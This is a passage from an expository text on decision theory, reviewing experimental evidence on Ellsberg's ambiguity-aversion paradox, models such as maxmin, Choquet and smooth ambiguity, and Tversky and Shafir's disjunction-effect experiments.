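About a third of the measurements put both switching points next to one third, as equal probabilities would predict. Random answers would have done so only about 6% of the time. The theories that assume strong ambiguity aversion did badly. In the best-fitting model, people start from roughly equal probabilities and make mistakes that lean slightly towards caution. They gave the answer that fitted their probabilities 90% of the time when it was the cautious one and 80% of the time when it was the bold one. A model without this bias fitted worse, but the data ruled it out only at the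 lenient 10% level.

Binmore and colleagues found much less aversion than they had expected, partly because they required two consistent answers from each person. If they had looked only at *r₁*, then 53%, 68% and 73% of the measurements in the three versions would have looked ambiguity averse, which is in line with the 60–70% that other researchers commonly report. Some published figures rest on a single comparison of this kind, which can't establish a violation of P2 because some set of probabilities always fits it.

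Ambiguity aversion also appears outside student samples. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, by Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, reports it in a survey population, along with a tendency to treat uncertain events as if they were closer to fifty-fifty than they are. People who showed more of this tendency were less likely to own stocks or a private business.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether people's choices fit all of the conditions behind expected utility at once. They found that choices under uncertainty were as consistent with expected utility as choices with known probabilities. This doesn't mean that the choices were fully consistent in either case, and unknown probabilities left more room for rival theories. People also differed a great deal, so any average, including "slightly more than half", covers some people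 who follow Savage closely and others who clearly don't.

### How far the pattern depends on the question

Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison, in *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, compared Ellsberg's two problems in one experiment and found much weaker effects with the three-colour urn than with the two-colour urns. This is a problem for using the paradox as evidence against P2, because the three-colour problem tests P2 more directly. The weaker effect may also help explain why Binmore and colleagues, who used three colours, found so little.

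Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are biased towards treating possibilities as equally likely. With two colours, this gives one half whether you think about the colours or about winning and losing. With three colours, thinking about the colours gives one third and thinking about winning and losing gives one half, so the two biases conflict. They found a similar bias in people who made no bets and were paid a fixed amount to fill urns with coloured chips.

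The likelihood of winning matters even more, because it can reverse the preference. In both of Ellsberg's set-ups, Crockett and colleagues found that people avoided ambiguity when a win was likely and weakly preferred it when a win was unlikely. Kocher and colleagues tested this with bags of up to ten colours, so that the known bag gave as little as a 10% chance of winning. They also ran versions where people could lose €20 from money the experimenters had given them.

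| Bet | Participants | Chose the unknown bag | Close to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 72 | 38.9% | 62.9% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 71 | 57.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 73 | 47.9% | 77.5% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 73 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Only the classic bet in the top row shows a majority of more than a few points for the known bag. For the unlikely win, the simple choice leaned towards the unknown bag, but not to a statistically significant degree, while the finer measurement showed a significant preference for ambiguity. The result for the unlikely loss was a surprise, since earlier studies had mostly found ambiguity aversion there. The aversion came back when Kocher and colleagues dropped everyone who was close to neutral, but that left only 25 people. They published the paper in 2018 under a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*,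 which seems closer to what the data support.

A preference for the unknown bag conflicts with Savage's theory just as a dislike of it does. If you prefer the unknown bag to a known 10% chance whichever of the ten colours you bet on, the probabilities you assign to the colours must add up to more than one.

Wording may matter too. Binmore and colleagues described the two-colour bets as "not red wins" at Harvard and as "black and white" in London, and the results differed significantly, although the bets were logically identical. The London participants were also about seven years younger on average, so the difference could come from the wording or the participants. Within each version, people's aversion to ambiguity depended on whether they were betting on one colour or two. The experimenters tentatively suggest that everyone can see that a bet on black alone depends on an unknown number,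 but it takes a moment to notice that a bet on "black or white" depends on a known one. They also cite earlier studies in which people avoided the ambiguous bet more when they saw it next to a known one than when they saw it alone.

Suspicion is a more serious worry. If you think the experimenter has stacked the unknown urn to save money, it is sensible to avoid it. The psychologist Briony Pulford found significantly more aversion after pointing out to people that there might be a trick. Binmore and colleagues tried to prevent suspicion by counting out and shuffling a practice deck in front of everyone, and they think this may partly explain their low figures. Letting people choose their own colour helps, but perhaps not completely, since an experimenter might know that most people pick red.

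Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, reviewed 69 studies from the previous decade and found four ways of setting the mix in the unknown urn. Usually the experimenter fills it. Sometimes an uninvolved person does, and one study used a researcher's four-year-old son on the assumption that young children don't act strategically. Other experimenters set the mix with a lottery or a natural quantity, such as the decimals of a temperature reading. Li and colleagues tried all four methods on 233 students and found no significant differences in ambiguity attitudes. This is some evidence that suspicion doesn't produce the whole effect, but with about 58 students per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

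Researchers have not settled what makes the effect larger or smaller. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the experiments, describes the results as mixed on this question and on whether laboratory choices predict behaviour elsewhere.

The lowest figure comes from *What I Disbelieve*, which had participants rate how strongly they disbelieved that each event would happen, rather than choose between bets in the usual way. Only 6.4% showed ambiguity aversion, which the study treats as a sign that the paradox may be an artefact of particular set-ups. But a rating of disbelief isn't a preference between acts, so it doesn't test P2. Ellsberg's own subjects tended to be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, but they still preferred to bet on red.

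## Explanations of the Ellsberg choices

People who choose red over black, and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", aren't acting on any single set of probabilities. To explain their choices, Ellsberg first ruled out the methods that decision theorists of his day recommended to people who know nothing about the chances. If you judge each bet by its worst result, or by a mix of its worst and best results, you should be indifferent between the bets, because all four can pay $100 and all four can pay nothing. Minimising regret, the gap between what you got and the most you could have got in that state, doesn't explain the choices either. When the ball is yellow, the two bets in each pair pay the same, so adding a prize on yellow creates no regret and gives you no reason to change your mind.

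You know that a third of the balls in the urn are red, so the chance of drawing black, *b*, is between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of drawing yellow is 2/3 − *b*. If winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of each bet is its chance of winning, which is 1/3 for bet I (red), *b* for bet II (black), 1 − *b* for bet III (red or yellow) and 2/3 for bet IV (black or yellow). The explanations differ mainly in how they treat *b*.

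### Ellsberg's rule

Ellsberg supposed that you have a best guess about the urn but little confidence in it, so you also ask how badly each bet could do if the guess is wrong. His rule gives each bet the score

*c* × (expected utility on your best guess) + (1 − *c*) × (lowest expected utility on any mix you think reasonable)

where *c* is your confidence in the guess, from 0 to 1. Suppose your best guess is 30 balls of each colour, you can't rule out any mix, and *c* is 1/4.

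| Bet | Best guess | Worst case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: black | 1/3 | 0 | 1/12 |
| III: red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

You choose I and IV, as Ellsberg's subjects usually did. You make the same choices at any confidence below 1, but the gaps between the scores shrink as confidence grows. At *c* = 3/4, bet II scores 1/4 and bet III scores 7/12. This fits Ellsberg's observation that people would pay somewhat more for a draw from the unknown urn after seeing a small sample from it. The rule also allows for trade-offs. Many people still preferred red after Ellsberg took one red ball out of the urn, but he expected them to switch if he removed enough.

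Someone who follows this rule acts as if the worst mix were somewhat more likely than they think it is, and which mix is worst depends on the bet. With *c* at 1/4, they give yellow a probability of 7/12 when considering a bet on black, but 1/12 when considering a bet on "red or yellow". P2 fails because this probability changes with the bet. The best-guess part of the score always obeys P2, and the worst-case part obeys it whenever the same mix is worst for all the bets involved. For instance, if every bet pays at least as much on yellow as on black, the worst mix is always the one with no yellow balls, and P2 holds.

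Ellsberg pointed out that the rule tends to favour familiar courses of action, and may do so even when they are riskier. People usually think they know the odds of carrying on as they are, but can only guess at the odds of an innovation. The rule as printed in 1961 doesn't cover the minority who choose II and III. Ellsberg noted that using the best case in place of the worst would produce their choices, and in his doctoral thesis the next year he combined the two cases in one formula.

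### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that uses only the worst case, without Ellsberg's best guess. You start with a set of probability distributions, calculate a bet's expected utility under each, and score the bet by the lowest result. If the probability of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, the four bets score 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so you again choose I over II and IV over III. Ellsberg had offered his rule as a plausible description, but Gilboa and Schmeidler derived theirs from conditions on preferences, as Savage had.

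The set in maxmin contains the probabilities you take seriously, which needn't be all those that are physically possible. Including them all gives a bet on black no value, which can look absurdly pessimistic. If you are sure that there are between 15 and 45 black balls, the scores are 1/3 for red, 1/6 for black, 1/2 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow. Ellsberg's rule gives the same scores when *c* is 1/2. His rule is always equivalent to maxmin with a smaller set, shrunk towards the best guess, so you can't tell from choices about this urn which rule someone is using.

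Maxmin keeps P2 for bets with known chances, and for groups of bets that have the same worst case. It also keeps a weaker relative of P2, which applies when you mix both options with the same sure prize. If you prefer *f* to *g*, you must also prefer a coin toss between *f* and a sure $50 to a coin toss between *g* and a sure $50. A prize on yellow isn't certain, and it can hedge a bet on black but not a bet on red, which P2 requires you to ignore.

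### Choquet expected utility

Schmeidler published another model in the same year, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. In this model you have a single set of weights for events, but the weights needn't add up as probabilities do. For the urn they might be:

- red: 1/3
- black: 1/6, and the same for yellow
- "red or yellow": 1/2, and the same for "red or black"
- "black or yellow": 2/3

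Black and yellow have a weight of 1/6 each but 2/3 together, because you know how many balls are black or yellow in total but not how many there are of each color. The score of a bet with a single prize is the weight of winning, so the bet on red scores 1/3, black 1/6, red or yellow 1/2, and black or yellow 2/3.

When there are several prizes, you rank them from best to worst, and each event's weight is the amount it adds to the weight of the events with better prizes. Suppose red wins the full $100 and yellow wins a smaller prize with a utility of 1/2. Adding yellow to red raises the weight from 1/3 to 1/2, so yellow gets a weight of 1/6 and the bet scores 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 5/12. If black wins the $100 instead, adding yellow raises the weight from 1/6 to 2/3, so yellow gets a weight of 1/2 and the bet also scores 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. You prefer red when yellow wins nothing, are indifferent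 when it wins the smaller prize, and prefer black when it wins the full $100.

The weight on yellow depends on which states rank above it, so P2 holds only among acts that rank the states in the same order. Bets I and II rank red and black in opposite orders, so a common prize on yellow can reverse the preference. With the weights above, Choquet expected utility is the same as maxmin with 15 to 45 black balls. With other weights the two models can differ, because Choquet weights can also describe people who like ambiguity, or who like it only when a win is unlikely.

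### The smooth model

In 2005, the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model that takes account of all the possible mixes, not only the worst one. You give each mix a probability, work out the bet's expected utility under each, apply a curved function to these utilities and average the results using the probabilities. If the function bends downwards, like a square root, you dislike bets whose expected utility varies a lot from one mix to another.

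Suppose you think there are only two possible urns, equally likely, one with 60 black balls and one with 60 yellow balls.

| Bet | Chance if 60 are black | Chance if 60 are yellow | Average of the square roots | Equally good known chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| II: black | 2/3 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.17 |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 0.789 | 0.62 |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 0.67 |

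The square root makes you choose I over II and IV over III, which would otherwise be ties. The model separates your beliefs about the urn, represented by ordinary probabilities, from your dislike of not knowing the mix, represented by the curve of the square root. P2 still holds for bets on a ball when you know the mix, and for bets on the mix itself, such as a bet that the urn has more black balls than yellow. It can fail for bets on a ball when you don't know the mix, because those bets depend on both the mix and the draw.

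In the table below, each score is the known chance of winning that would be equally good.

| Rule | I: red | II: black | III: red or yellow | IV: black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal chances | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ellsberg's rule, confidence 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Maxmin, any mix possible | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Choquet, with the weights above | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
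| Smooth, square root, two urns | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

None of these models ranks an act above another that is better in every state. In their usual versions, they all reduce to expected utility when the chances are known, so they can't explain the Allais choices, where people violate P2 with numbered lottery tickets.

### Failing to combine two lotteries

The economist Uzi Segal suggested in 1987 that an unknown urn feels like a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines the mix of colours, and the second determines which ball is drawn. Combining the probabilities from both stages would give a single probability for each colour. Segal proposed that people instead value the second stage, then treat that value as a prize in the first.

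This only matters if people also distort known chances. Suppose you treat a chance *p* as if it were *p*/(2 − *p*), so that 1/3 counts as 1/5, 1/2 counts as 1/3, and 2/3 counts as 1/2. Take the same two equally likely urns as before:

- Bet I has a known chance of 1/3, which is worth 1/5.
- Bet II gives you an even chance of an urn worth 1/2 and an even chance of one worth nothing. The even chance counts as 1/3, so the bet is worth 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
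- Bet III gives you at least an urn worth 1/5, and an even chance of one worth 1. It is worth 1/5 + 1/3 × 4/5 = 7/15.
- Bet IV has a known chance of 2/3, which is worth 1/2.

On one account, people have no particular feelings about unknown chances, and they choose I over II and IV over III because they don't multiply the chances of the two stages. Multiplying would give bet II a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the same as bet I. If this account is right, people should be just as wary of a two-stage lottery whose chances are all known.

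In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested this with four urns of ten balls each. People picked a colour to bet on for each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. The computer drew a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was above that price, so people did best by naming their true price. In one round 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in another 38 people could win 20.

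| Urn | Mix of the ten balls | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | a random ticket, 0 to 10, gives the number of red balls | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | a random ticket makes all ten red or all ten black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give an even chance of winning, but the explanations predict different patterns in how people price them. Under maxmin in its usual form, all three should have the same price, and only urn 2 should be discounted. Under Segal's account, urns 1 and 4 should have the same price, because a single even chance decides the outcome in each, and urn 3 should have a different one. If people apply the smooth model's curve to known lotteries too, the price should fall from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4.

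Of the 142 people, 23 gave the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4, and 22 of those also gave that price for the unknown urn. Of the 119 who priced the known urns differently, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from urn 1. Halevy sorted 58 people into Segal's pattern, 58 into the falling pattern, 25 into expected utility and one into maxmin. This sorting is less certain than the first result, because 47 people fitted none of the patterns and Halevy assigned them by assuming they had made small errors. The 17 people who named half the prize for every urn may have done so because it was a round number, but the link between how people priced the known urns and the unknown urn remained when Halevy left them out.

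Halevy also describes a reason why the falling pattern might make sense. Suppose you draw two balls, with replacement, and each can win. With urn 1, you have a 25% chance of winning both times and a 25% chance of winning neither. With urn 4, both chances are 50%, since every ball has the same colour. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore prefer urn 1. Uncertain prospects usually come in bundles like this, and people may carry the habit over to a single draw, where it has no benefit.

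In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) ran a similar test in Paris with 115 students and a €50 prize, and did not find the near-perfect link. Klibanoff had a stake in the result because he had helped develop the smooth model, which doesn't need people to mishandle lotteries with known probabilities.

| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
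|---|---|---|
| Combined known lotteries correctly | 23 | 17 |
| … but priced the unknown urn differently | 1 | 4 |
| Priced the unknown urn like the known one | 28 | 30 |
| … but didn't combine known lotteries correctly | 6 | 17 |

The four exceptions in the second row were all ambiguity-averse engineering students at an elite school. They were among 11 engineers who combined lotteries correctly, while none of the 6 other students who did so were ambiguity averse. These numbers are small, but they count against the idea that ambiguity aversion is only a mistake in arithmetic. So does a later experiment by Halevy, cited by Abdellaoui and colleagues, in which 20% to 30% of people still weren't neutral towards ambiguity after he had taught them to combine the lotteries. Chew, Miao and Zhong (2023) tested more than 900 people and found that 64% of those with low scores on a cognitive test were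 averse to a fully unknown bet, as were 66% of those with high scores.

Other studies suggest that not knowing the odds matters in addition to the two stages. In 1992 Michele Bernasconi and Graham Loomes gave people a version of the three-colour urn in which a known lottery settled the mix of black and yellow, and found Ellsberg's pattern less often than experimenters usually do. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the students and policy makers combined the stages correctly when the lotteries were simple and the chances known. Their attitudes to two-stage bets were much more closely linked to their attitudes to ambiguity when the chances of the mixes were a matter of judgment. I think many people dislike both two-stage lotteries and unknown urns, partly for the same reason, and a smaller group dislikes only unknown urns.

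### Feeling less competent

Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991 that people dislike betting where they feel ignorant. They found that people who feel knowledgeable about a subject would often rather bet on their own judgment than on a lottery they think equally likely to win, even though the lottery's chances are precise and their own are vague. Ellsberg similarly expected an American who knew nothing about cricket to bet happily on which side a die would send in to bat, but not to follow Savage's axioms when betting heavily on who would win the match.

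Craig Fox and Tversky took this further in 1995, proposing that people avoid an unknown urn because something reminds them of how little they know, such as a known urn beside it or an experimenter who has seen inside. On this account, someone who saw only the bet on black would treat it as roughly a one-in-three chance. In their experiments, people who saw both kinds of bet priced the one with known odds higher, but the difference was not significant when people weren't comparing the two.

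Halevy doubts that the second result shows much. People find it harder to put a price on a single bet than to say which of two is better. If prices for single bets are partly arbitrary, a difference between the known and the unknown urn could easily go undetected. The account also doesn't reconcile the choices with P2, because P2 is a condition on comparisons, and someone who avoids black only when red is on offer still violates it.

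Experimenters can also set up a bet in which nobody is better informed than the participant. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin compared an urn with a known mix, one whose mix somebody else knew, and one whose mix nobody could know. People valued the urn with the unknowable mix between the other two, so other people's knowledge seems to account for part of the effect. In Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment, a participant filled the unknown urn by drawing two covered balls from a bag, so not even the experimenter knew what was in it. Still, 85 of the 115 students priced it differently from the known urn, though some of them priced it higher.

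### Suspecting a rigged urn

Suspecting that the urn holds very few black balls is an opinion about the mix, and it doesn't lead to Ellsberg's choices. With 10 black balls and 50 yellow ones, bets I to IV have 30, 10, 80 and 60 winning balls, so the better choices are I and III, which P2 allows.

To get Ellsberg's pattern, you have to think that the urn's contents change with the bet you are offered. You might expect 10 black balls when you are offered a bet on black, and 10 yellow balls when you are offered a bet on "red or yellow". Bets I to IV then have 30, 10, 40 and 60 winning balls, so choosing I and IV maximises your chances. This does not violate the sure-thing principle, because the states depend on what you are offered, and a correct table would have to include the trickery.

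Ellsberg assumed that subjects would wonder whether the experimenter had rigged the urn, how, and what other bets were coming. He thought that such hunches would go into a subject's best guess, and that they seemed to cancel out, since his subjects didn't care whether they bet on black or on yellow.

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) let people in Rotterdam pick their own winning colour in a version of the three-colour urn. One participant decided the mix of colours without knowing how it would affect anyone's winnings, and the other 157 bet on it. The urn had 33 red cards out of 100, so avoiding ambiguity cost about 5 cents in expected winnings on a €10 prize. About a third of the participants were ambiguity averse even so, and 42% were neutral. The cost probably moved a few mildly averse people into the neutral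 group, but suspicion that the urn was rigged can hardly explain the choices of the third who paid it.

If people can choose their colour in the two-colour problem, they can toss a coin to decide between red and black, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the mix. Anyone who thinks of this has no reason to avoid the unknown urn, so experiments that let people choose may underestimate ambiguity aversion.

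### Do the violations shrink as people learn the mix?

If people violate P2 because they don't know the chances, they should stop violating it as they learn them. Learning the chances would raise *c* towards 1 in Ellsberg's rule, shrink the set of distributions in maxmin, and concentrate the probability on one mix in the smooth model.

Nicholls, Romm and Zimper (2015), in *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, tested this with 63 students in Johannesburg. The urn held 20 red, 20 yellow and 60 blue balls, and the students knew only that there were 100 balls. They answered 15 pairs of questions like the following, with prizes that varied from pair to pair (the amounts here are illustrative):

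| Bet | Red | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R50 | R0 | R100 |
| B | R50 | R50 | R50 |
| A′ | R0 | R0 | R100 |
| B′ | R0 | R50 | R50 |

The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on red, and both bets in a pair pay the same on red. Under P2, anyone who chooses A should therefore choose A′, and anyone who chooses B should choose B′. After every answer, 31 of the students drew a ball from the urn, put it back and saw what they would have won. The other 32 got no feedback.

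The students who saw draws learned about the urn. At the end, they estimated the mix at 25% red, 21% yellow and 54% blue on average, while the others guessed about a third for each colour. Violations of P2 showed no clear trend among the students who saw draws, but fell by about one percentage point per round among those who saw none and could only think. Over all 15 rounds, the students who saw draws violated P2 in about 41% of the pairs, and the others in about 20%.

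Nicholls and colleagues call the result puzzling. In the working-paper version, they took it as evidence against models that reduce to expected utility when there is no ambiguity, and as compatible with prospect theory, in which people also distort known probabilities. The design fits that reading because bet B is a sure thing, and once you know the mix, the questions become a version of the Allais problem.

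I wouldn't put much weight on the experiment, though. Someone answering at random would violate P2 half the time, so a steady rate of 41% could be mostly noise. The group that saw the draws also seems to have started with a violation rate about 13 points higher, which suggests that the two groups differed by chance. Each draw came between questions, so a student could reasonably have changed their mind about the urn halfway through a pair. Unlike Ellsberg's subjects, most of the violators chose A and B′, which in these models is a sign of liking ambiguity. Most other experiments find more people who dislike it.

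### Choices that separate the accounts

Maxmin and the smooth model with a concave curve have trouble explaining choices when a win is unlikely. With ten colours in a bag and no reason to favour any of them, both imply that a bet on one colour is worth less than a known 10% chance of the same prize. Kocher and colleagues and Crockett and colleagues found a weak preference for the bet on the colour. Choquet weights can account for this because they don't have to add up to 1, so each of the ten colours can have a weight of 0.12.

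Two-stage lotteries with known probabilities show part of the same pattern. Abdellaoui and colleagues measured how much less people would accept for a two-stage lottery than for a simple one with the same overall chance of winning €50. The difference was €0.36 when the chance was 1 in 12, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, but it rose to €1.20 at an even chance and €2.23 at 11 in 12. Aversion to two-stage lotteries therefore grows with the chance of winning, much as ambiguity aversion does, which gives some support for a common cause.

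Experimenters can also vary how much people know about the mix. Chew, Miao and Zhong (2017), in *Partial Ambiguity*, used decks of 100 red and black cards. In some decks the number of red cards lay in a range around 50, in others it lay near one end or the other, and in others it was one of just two numbers. They paired these with lotteries in which every allowed mix was equally likely. In a seminar summary of the experiment, Chew reported that people disliked having more possible mixes, both when the range around 50 grew and when the ranges at the two ends did. Maxmin is compatible with that, but it doesn't explain why attitudes to the unknown decks went together with attitudes to the matching lotteries. Two-stage models like Segal's explain both. But when there were only two possible mixes, people treated the unknown deck and the matching lottery differently, and a two-stage model has no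 obvious way to distinguish them.

Most of these explanations have the most trouble with a result about bets on two balls. Suppose you draw a ball from an unknown urn of red and black balls, put it back, draw again, and win if the colours match. If a share *p* of the balls are red, your chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 50% for an even mix, 52% for 60–40, and 82% for 90–10. The bet is never worse than a known even chance, so someone who works through the possible mixes and fears the worst one has no reason to avoid it. But Jabarian (2022), in a two-ball version of Ellsberg's problem, found that people may avoid ambiguity even when the risky alternative is objectively worse. They might dislike ambiguity for its own sake, find the bet too complicated, or not have thought through the cases. None of the models in the table above allows for any of these reasons.

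## The two-stage gamble

Most explanations of the Ellsberg choices start with someone who doesn't know the chances. In Tversky and Shafir's problem, people know the chances because the gamble is a coin toss, but they still seem to violate the sure-thing principle.

### The experiment

Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just played the coin bet once, with $200 to win and $100 to lose. In one version they had won, in another they had lost, and in the third they would learn the result only after deciding whether to play again. The second bet, also hypothetical, was worth $50 on average but carried a 50% chance of losing $100.

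*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment in which 98 students answered all three versions, starting with "won", then "lost" a week later and "don't know" ten days after that. Tversky and Shafir mixed these problems with similar ones and told the students to treat each decision separately, so that the connection wouldn't be obvious.

Because the "don't know" version always came last, the students might simply have gone off gambling by then. Tversky and Shafir therefore also gave the three versions to three separate groups. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, list the acceptance rates from both designs, which are almost the same:

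| Result of the first bet | 98 people answering all three versions | Three groups of 71, one version each |
|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | 69% | 69% |
| Lost $100 | 59% | 57% |
| Don't know | 36% | 38% |

Using separate groups avoids order effects, but it can't show that any one person was inconsistent. *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* (Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, 2024) describes a hypothetical population in which half the people would accept only after a win and the other half only after a loss. All of them refuse when they don't know the result. The acceptance rates are then 50% after a win, 50% after a loss and 0% when the result is unknown, but nobody has violated the sure-thing principle.

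The individual answers of the 98 students are better evidence. Forty students accepted the second gamble both after a win and after a loss. When they didn't know the result of the first, 14 of these 40 accepted and 26 refused. Those 26, 27% of all the students, gave the most common of the eight possible combinations of answers.

Some of the 26 may have changed their minds over ten days. Shafir and Tversky argue that unreliable answers can't explain the whole pattern. The acceptance rates support them, since careless answering would pull the rate towards one half and 36% is well below that. But later experimenters have had mixed success in repeating the result.

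### Why expected utility requires a yes

The outcome depends on two tosses, so there are four states, each with a probability of one quarter. The table shows your net gain or loss in each state.

| Act | Win, then win | Win, then lose | Lose, then win | Lose, then lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the second bet | +$400 | +$100 | +$100 | −$200 |
| Refuse it | +$200 | +$200 | −$100 | −$100 |

Let *w* be the money you had before the first bet, and *u* the utility of money. If you accept after a win, then

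½*u*(*w* + 400) + ½*u*(*w* + 100) > *u*(*w* + 200)

If you accept after a loss, then

½*u*(*w* + 100) + ½*u*(*w* − 200) > *u*(*w* − 100)

If you don't know the result, each of these situations has a probability of one half:

EU(accept) = ½ × [½*u*(*w* + 400) + ½*u*(*w* + 100)] + ½ × [½*u*(*w* + 100) + ½*u*(*w* − 200)]

EU(refuse) = ½ × *u*(*w* + 200) + ½ × *u*(*w* − 100)

The first bracket is larger than *u*(*w* + 200) and the second is larger than *u*(*w* − 100), so accepting must have the higher expected utility. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of *u*, so it covers people who hate risk as well as people who love it. The first coin doesn't have to be fair either, because any two probabilities that add up to one give the same result.

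For example, suppose your utility is the logarithm of your wealth, a common way to model someone who dislikes risk. If you start with $1,000, accepting the second gamble raises your expected utility by 0.034 after a win and by 0.041 after a loss. When you don't know the result, the gain is the average of the two, about 0.038, so you accept. If you start with only $250, accepting raises your expected utility by 0.058 after a win but lowers it by 0.126 after a loss. The average is −0.034, so you refuse when you don't know the result. Accepting after a win, refusing after a loss and refusing when you don't know is therefore consistent with expected utility. So is accepting after a win, refusing after a loss and accepting when you don't know, for someone with a different *u*. Only people who give the same answer in both known cases can violate the principle.

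The proof assumes that each result is worth the same to you whether or not you knew about the first toss when you decided. You could try to defend the 26 students by saying that betting without knowing the first result is unpleasant in itself, which redescribes the consequences. But curiosity gives you no reason to refuse, because you learn the first result as soon as you decide, whichever way you decide.

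Refusing isn't obviously the cautious choice. Accepting the second gamble lowers your chance of ending up behind from 50% to 25%, although you could then be down $200 instead of $100. In *Decision under Conflict*, his final report to the US Air Force office that funded some of this research, Tversky (1992) mentions separate work in which people sometimes turned down a single gamble but accepted a series of them. The students who refused here did nearly the opposite, turning down a second bet when they already had one running.

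Not knowing the result of the first bet isn't enough on its own to make people refuse the second. In another version, Tversky and Shafir added $400 to both results of the first bet, so that the students had won either $600 or $300. The second bet was still an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. They divided 171 students into three equal groups. Of those who knew they had won $600, 75% accepted the second bet, as did 69% of those who knew they had won $300 and 73% of those who didn't know which they had won, so not knowing no longer lowered acceptance. In this version the students would end up ahead whatever happened, while in the original the first toss decided whether they were ahead or behind when offered the second bet. Tversky and Shafir took this as support for their view that people refuse when they lack a definite reason to accept.

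### The Hawaii holiday

Tversky and Shafir found a similar pattern in a problem without any gambling. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam at the end of the autumn term and felt tired. The students could buy a very cheap five-day Christmas holiday in Hawaii, but the offer ended the next day. They could also pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for one more day. One group imagined that they had passed, and another that they had failed and would have to retake the exam after the holidays. A third group wouldn't get the result until the day after the offer ended, so they could learn it before deciding only if they paid the $5.

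| Choice | Passed (67 students) | Failed (67 students) | Don't know yet (66 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

In standard decision theory, news is worth paying for only if it might change what you do. If you would buy the holiday whether you passed or failed, paying to wait for the result gets you the same holiday for $5 more.

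Tversky and Shafir checked whether the people who would go to Hawaii after a pass were the same ones who would go after a fail. They asked another 123 students whether they would buy the holiday in each case, and two thirds gave the same answer both times. Only about a third would have chosen differently depending on the result, but 61% of the students who didn't know their result had chosen to pay to wait for it.

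About 30% of students paid the $5 even when they already knew their result, perhaps because they wanted another day to think, which complicates the comparison. Together with the third whose decision depended on the exam, they make up about 63%, enough to account for all the students who paid without knowing their result. But this assumes that hardly anyone belongs to both groups, and more overlap seems likely, since someone torn about the trip would probably want more time and also be swayed by the result. Still, the holiday problem is weaker evidence of individual violations than the 26 students who refused the second bet, though it has been easier to reproduce. When Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated both problems from *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, they found the holiday effect again but not the gambling one.

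### The prisoner's dilemma

In the coin problem and the holiday problem, people don't know how something outside their control turned out. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) looked at cases where people don't know what another person has chosen. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or compete. The amounts below are invented but have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

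| Your choice | You get, if the other cooperates | You get, if the other competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $8 | $2 |
| Compete | $10 | $4 |

Competing earns you $2 more whatever the other player does. But you each get $4 if you both compete and $8 if you both cooperate.

Eighty people played a series of these games on a computer for real money. They faced a different unknown player each time and didn't hear how any game had turned out. Sometimes they learned the other player's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had competed, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

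These rates are stronger evidence than those for the gamble. Even if no one cooperated in both known cases, at most 3% + 16% = 19% of the choices could come from people who would cooperate in one of them. So in at least 18% of cases, people must have cooperated when they didn't know the other's move but would have competed once they knew it, whatever it was. (This assumes that choices were fairly steady from game to game.) Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found evidence of the effect when players stated their own guess about the other's move instead of learning it from the experimenter, and also in a game that isn't a dilemma.

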